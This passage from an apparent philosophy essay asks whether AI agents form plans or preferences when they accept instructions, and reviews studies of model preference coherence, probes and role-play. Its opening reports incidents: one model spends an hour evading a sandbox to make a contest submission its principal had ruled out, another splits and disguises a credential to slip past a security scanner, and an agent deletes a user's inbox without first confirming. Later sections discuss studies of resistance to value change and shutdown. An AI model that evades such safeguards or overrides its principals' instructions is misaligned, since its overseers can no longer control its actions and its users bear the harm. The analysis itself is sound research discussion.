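In effect, the model put the contest's instructions above OpenAI's, although OpenAI, not the contest's organisers, was its principal. The reason is unknown. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, but it doesn't say whether the instruction about Slack was still in this model's text. The model may also have read the contest's rules as part of its job. Neither possibility explains the hour it spent getting around the sandbox, since the sandbox was blocking it throughout.

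Earlier models in the same position found no weakness in the sandbox and gave up on the GitHub submission. They seem to have made the same choice between the two instructions, but they did no harm because they were less persistent. Greater persistence usually helps an agent on long tasks, but it also increases the harm from following the wrong instruction. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

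The cause is clearer in another case from the same company. A model working on a problem tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, but a security scanner blocked its command because it contained an access credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so it had noticed the restriction and disregarded it.

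OpenAI responded by suspending access to the model and making several changes at once. It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which it says made the model behave as intended for longer. This training gave the model a general disposition to keep the instructions it receives, rather than a permanent copy of any particular one. The company also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect. The monitor can catch both an agent that disregards an instruction and one that has lost it.

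The inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues originated in a February 2026 case. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote that she had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it rush through deleting her inbox. The experiment shows that compaction can produce this behaviour, but not that it did in her case. Finding out would require checking whether her instruction was still in the agent's context when it deleted the first email.

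## Where the comparison with human agents breaks down

Finding the instruction in an agent's context would still not show that the agent had accepted it. Suppose the manager tells the warehouse agent to hold the shipment, and it replies, "Understood. I'll hold it until Friday." That reply would be good evidence of an intention if it came from a human assistant. But a language model has learned from human writing how people answer such orders, so we should expect the reply whether or not the model has anything worth calling a plan.

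Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether models comply with our instructions or only produce text mechanically, as a printer does. He points out that people converse for reasons. For example, we ask a question because we want to know something and think our hearer may know it. We can likewise ask whether the warehouse agent leaves the boxes alone because it plans to, because it prefers to, or for no reason of its own.

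### Having a plan and describing one

Interpretationists hold that an agent has whatever attitudes best explain its behaviour. Suppose the warehouse agent turns a courier away and books another for Friday. On this view, if we can predict this by assuming that it intends to hold the shipment, then it does intend to. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that every viable theory of this kind implies that language agents have beliefs and desires. The worry is that the standard is too easy to meet, since some versions might also imply that a thermometer has beliefs and desires. An interpretationist can add conditions to exclude thermometers, but then has to say whether language models meet them.

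Interpretationism also makes it hard to distinguish plans from preferences. Both predict the same behaviour until something disrupts it, so we might be sure that an agent has one or the other but have no grounds for saying which.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes the models we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that leave open whether they are real agents with real beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. We can put off that decision if we only want to predict whether the boxes will stay, but less easily if we want to know whether an agent that ships them has broken its word.

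Other philosophers look for suitable states inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both its internal representations and its dispositions to act. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that we need to identify attitudes as well as their contents. A model's representation of the boxes being in the warehouse on Friday could be part of an intention, a wish, a prediction or a supposition.

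In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) searched for such a state in two open-weight models. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks, then trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates how much the model favours a task from its internal activations. On new tasks, the estimates correlated with the models' preferences at about 0.87 and 0.94. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, the researchers then shifted the activations for one task up and those for the other down along the probe's direction, and the model chose the task they had shifted up about 99% of the time. This is much better evidence than a reply, but it shows only that the model ranks tasks, not that it has a plan.

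It is defensible to require suitable internal states before attributing intentions to a model, even though we attribute intentions to one another without checking for them. We know that other people are built much as we are, but a model that has learned from human text could write like someone with a plan even if it worked quite differently.

Another view is that the plan belongs to a character the model is playing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a dialogue agent to an improviser who hasn't settled on one role. The agent keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrows it as the conversation continues. On this view, "I'll hold it" is what a helpful assistant would say at this point. Gilg and colleagues found some support for this. By default, their probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but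 when a prompt told Gemma-3-27B to play an evil character, the order reversed.

The comparison with acting works less well once the model has tools. An actor who plays a burglar doesn't steal anything, but a model that plays an assistant holding a shipment really does keep the boxes in the warehouse. An actor also has wishes of his own apart from the role, whereas Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences that stay the same whatever character the model plays. If there is nobody behind the role, the character may be the best candidate for the owner of the plan.

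### Four tests

A disruption could show whether "Hold the shipment" gave the agent a plan that depends on the order or a preference for having the boxes in the warehouse. Here is what each hypothesis predicts:

| Disruption | Plan that depends on the order | Preference for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The manager withdraws the order | The agent stops pursuing it | The agent carries on |
| Holding the boxes requires a step that nobody mentioned | The agent takes the step | The agent takes the step if the preference guides its actions |
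| Success at an unrelated task would keep the boxes there longer | No extra effort | Extra effort |
| The agent can pay to block a countermand | It pays nothing | It pays something |

To test withdrawal, the manager should say "Forget what I said about Friday" rather than "Send it now", because the agent might obey the latter simply as the newest order. A courier also has to be at the door, since otherwise the boxes would stay where they are whatever the agent intended. If the agent no longer turns the courier away, it may have had a plan, or it may have a general preference for doing what the manager wants. If it still turns the courier away, it may prefer to keep the boxes, or it may be copying its own earlier actions, as the portfolio managers tested by Arike and colleagues apparently did. A tester could check for copying by deleting those actions from the text, leaving both of the manager's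 messages in place, and seeing whether the agent now lets the courier in.

To test the unmentioned step, suppose an email says that a van will collect the boxes on Wednesday unless someone cancels it. An agent that cancels the van without a reminder is doing more than describing a plan. But an effective preference should lead it to do the same, so cancelling isn't evidence for a change in plans over a change in preferences. If the agent doesn't cancel, it may have missed the email.

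For the unrelated task, a tester could ask the agent to translate a letter and promise that a good translation will keep the boxes in place for another week. Extra effort would suggest that the agent wants them there, although the tester would need to check that it doesn't work harder whenever someone mentions a reward. If it makes no extra effort, it could still have a preference that affects only its choices about shipments.

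An agent would give the clearest sign of preferring the outcome if it spent part of its courier budget on muting the manager's phone. Even then, it might only be imitating the many stories about machines that resist orders. An agent that spends nothing may have no such preference, or it may find the price too high or not realize that a phone call could end the order.

### Whether models have stable rankings

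These tests look for the effects of a ranking, so it matters whether language models have stable rankings. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Someone who answered at random would rank three outcomes in a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems, some of them disturbing. They calculate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

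Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this last result came from the lack of a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added the answer "No preference", it chose that in every comparison. So a ranking from forced choices may not predict what the model says when it can decline to choose. The forced answers could still be meaningful, because a person with a slight bias might also choose the neutral answer to avoid revealing it.

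In both studies the models only had to answer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out, or at least begin, the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. The more capable models chose the short version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. They were also less likely than the other models to rank questions in circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A (the correlation between capability and circular rankings was −0.67).

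However, several models strongly favoured the option in a particular position. Excluding these models weakened the correlation to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for professional tasks, and the latter could easily be due to chance. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues reply that a circular ranking is incoherent whatever causes it. That is true, but we can't infer from a habit of picking option A which task the model prefers.

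Other work from 2026 also finds some order in models' choices but no fixed ranking. According to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a standard model of consumer choice fits language models' choices, but changing the prompt can greatly shift the preferences inferred from them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely various events are and what it would decide, then work out which costs would make its decisions rational. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues summarise the result as only moderate coherence.

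### Whether the rankings affect anything else

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a close version of the translation test. They worked out how seven models ranked outcomes such as policies and lives saved in different countries. The rankings were consistent enough to predict 94% of new choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Zhou and Ackerman paired each entry for an outcome the model ranked high with a matching entry for one it ranked low, and other language models judged the pairs without knowing which was which.

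| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the former |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against not urging it | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly produce better work, since they did when someone urged them to, but their own rankings made no detectable difference to how well they wrote. They weren't simply dismissing the sponsor as fictional, because they wrote worse entries when the prize would fund something harmful.

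If these results hold more widely, an instruction can change what a model does without working through the preferences that forced choices measure. This counts against the simple view that models follow instructions because the instructions change their preferences. It is weaker evidence that instructions work by changing plans, because nobody tested whether the urging produced a plan.

Rankings do carry over to some behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* because a model can't strategically pursue a misaligned goal unless its preferences affect what it does. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Recommending a charity is a way of ranking options, so a ranking could plausibly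 affect it more than it affects the quality of an essay. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models showed more concern for others and the environment when asked about their preferences than when they played strategic games, where they favoured their own payoffs.

There is less evidence on the other tests. Mazeika and colleagues gave models 20 short scenarios in which one situation could lead to another. They found that the larger the model, the more its ranking of the earlier situation depended on what that situation was likely to lead to. This shows that the models ranked situations partly as means to an end, but they didn't have to take any steps toward one.

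They also described futures in which a model's own preferences had changed, and found that larger models ranked the bigger changes lower. The researchers call this a fall in "corrigibility", but add that it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. A person might likewise dislike the thought of caring about different things in ten years but do nothing to prevent it.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether eight models would give up points to avoid a penalty or gain a reward. A model had to pick 1, 2 or 3 and score as many points as possible. Picking 3 scored the most, but the prompt said it would also bring a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, there was no penalty, but picking 2 earned the model free time. The researchers found coherent trade-offs in only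 5 of 48 combinations of model and consequence, and no trade-offs of any kind in 26. No model made a coherent trade-off for oversight or shutdown, the penalties most like a countermand.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to a coherent pattern on oversight. It always took the points at some levels of severity and never did at others, but the change between them was too uneven to count as coherent. No one carried out the threats in the game, which also included an instruction to maximise points. A model that picked 3 despite the threat of shutdown may have had no preference about shutdown, or it may have been following that instruction, much as the reluctant assistant does.

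### Differences that depend on design

When a human assistant says "Fine, I'll hold it", he usually reports a decision and can expect a reproach if he goes back on it. The agent's reply may report nothing, and an agent that keeps no record of the conversation can't learn from a reproach later. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that the reply has no literal meaning, because models can't plausibly have the intentions that meaning requires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explore the milder possibility that a model's text inherits its meaning from human writing. "I'll hold it" could then mean what it seems to mean without committing anyone, like the same sentence in a library book. Developers can narrow this gap by making each accepted order add an entry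 to a register and having the scaffold block every command to ship until someone with authority removes the entry.

The manager's assistant is also one person, whereas many copies of a model can run at once. Congdon lists several things we might be talking to, including the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of it and a single thread of conversation. Chalmers chooses the thread. If he is right, an order that the agent accepts in one conversation doesn't commit the copy in the next, and a plan made in one conversation belongs only there. But the copies share their weights, so they would all have any preference that comes from training. A countermand has to reach every copy that has received the order. A shared register would solve much of this problem, as a noticeboard does for a human team.

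An AI agent's continuity also depends on its design. The shopper who decided in July to shop on a Thursday in August kept that intention even when she wasn't thinking about it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* would call such an attitude dispositional, as opposed to currently active. A saved note can serve the same purpose for an AI agent if the scaffold loads it on that Thursday. But as with an edited system message, anyone who can edit the note can change the agent's plan without telling it. Developers can restrict who edits the notes and keep a history of the changes.

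The same weights produce both what a model does and what it appears to prefer, and this difference from humans is harder to design away. The reluctant assistant changed his plan while his wish stayed the same, but training can change both in a model at once. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to make the same choices as a simulated citizens' assembly, and the model's political bias fell even in scenarios that weren't part of the training.

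A prompt can have a similar effect for the length of a conversation. When Gilg and colleagues added a line such as "you adore cheese", both the models' choices about cheese and the probe's estimates shifted. Telling a human assistant that he adores cheese would not make him adore it. A model can be instructed what to prefer, and it may have no contrary wish left that would distinguish complying from wanting to. Even if a developer stores the manager's orders outside the weights, a prompt can still shift the preferences of the model that reads them.

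Finally, AI agents may have different reasons from people for keeping to a plan. Of Bratman's two reasons, shortage of time seems less important for a model that can reconsider the shipment in seconds. But reconsidering still costs money, and the model might wrongly change its mind. If it has an independent 1% chance of doing so at each review, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred reviews. Cheaper and more reliable models would reduce both problems, but coordination would still matter however quickly they could reconsider. A customer who has arranged for someone to open his warehouse on Friday needs the boxes to come that day.
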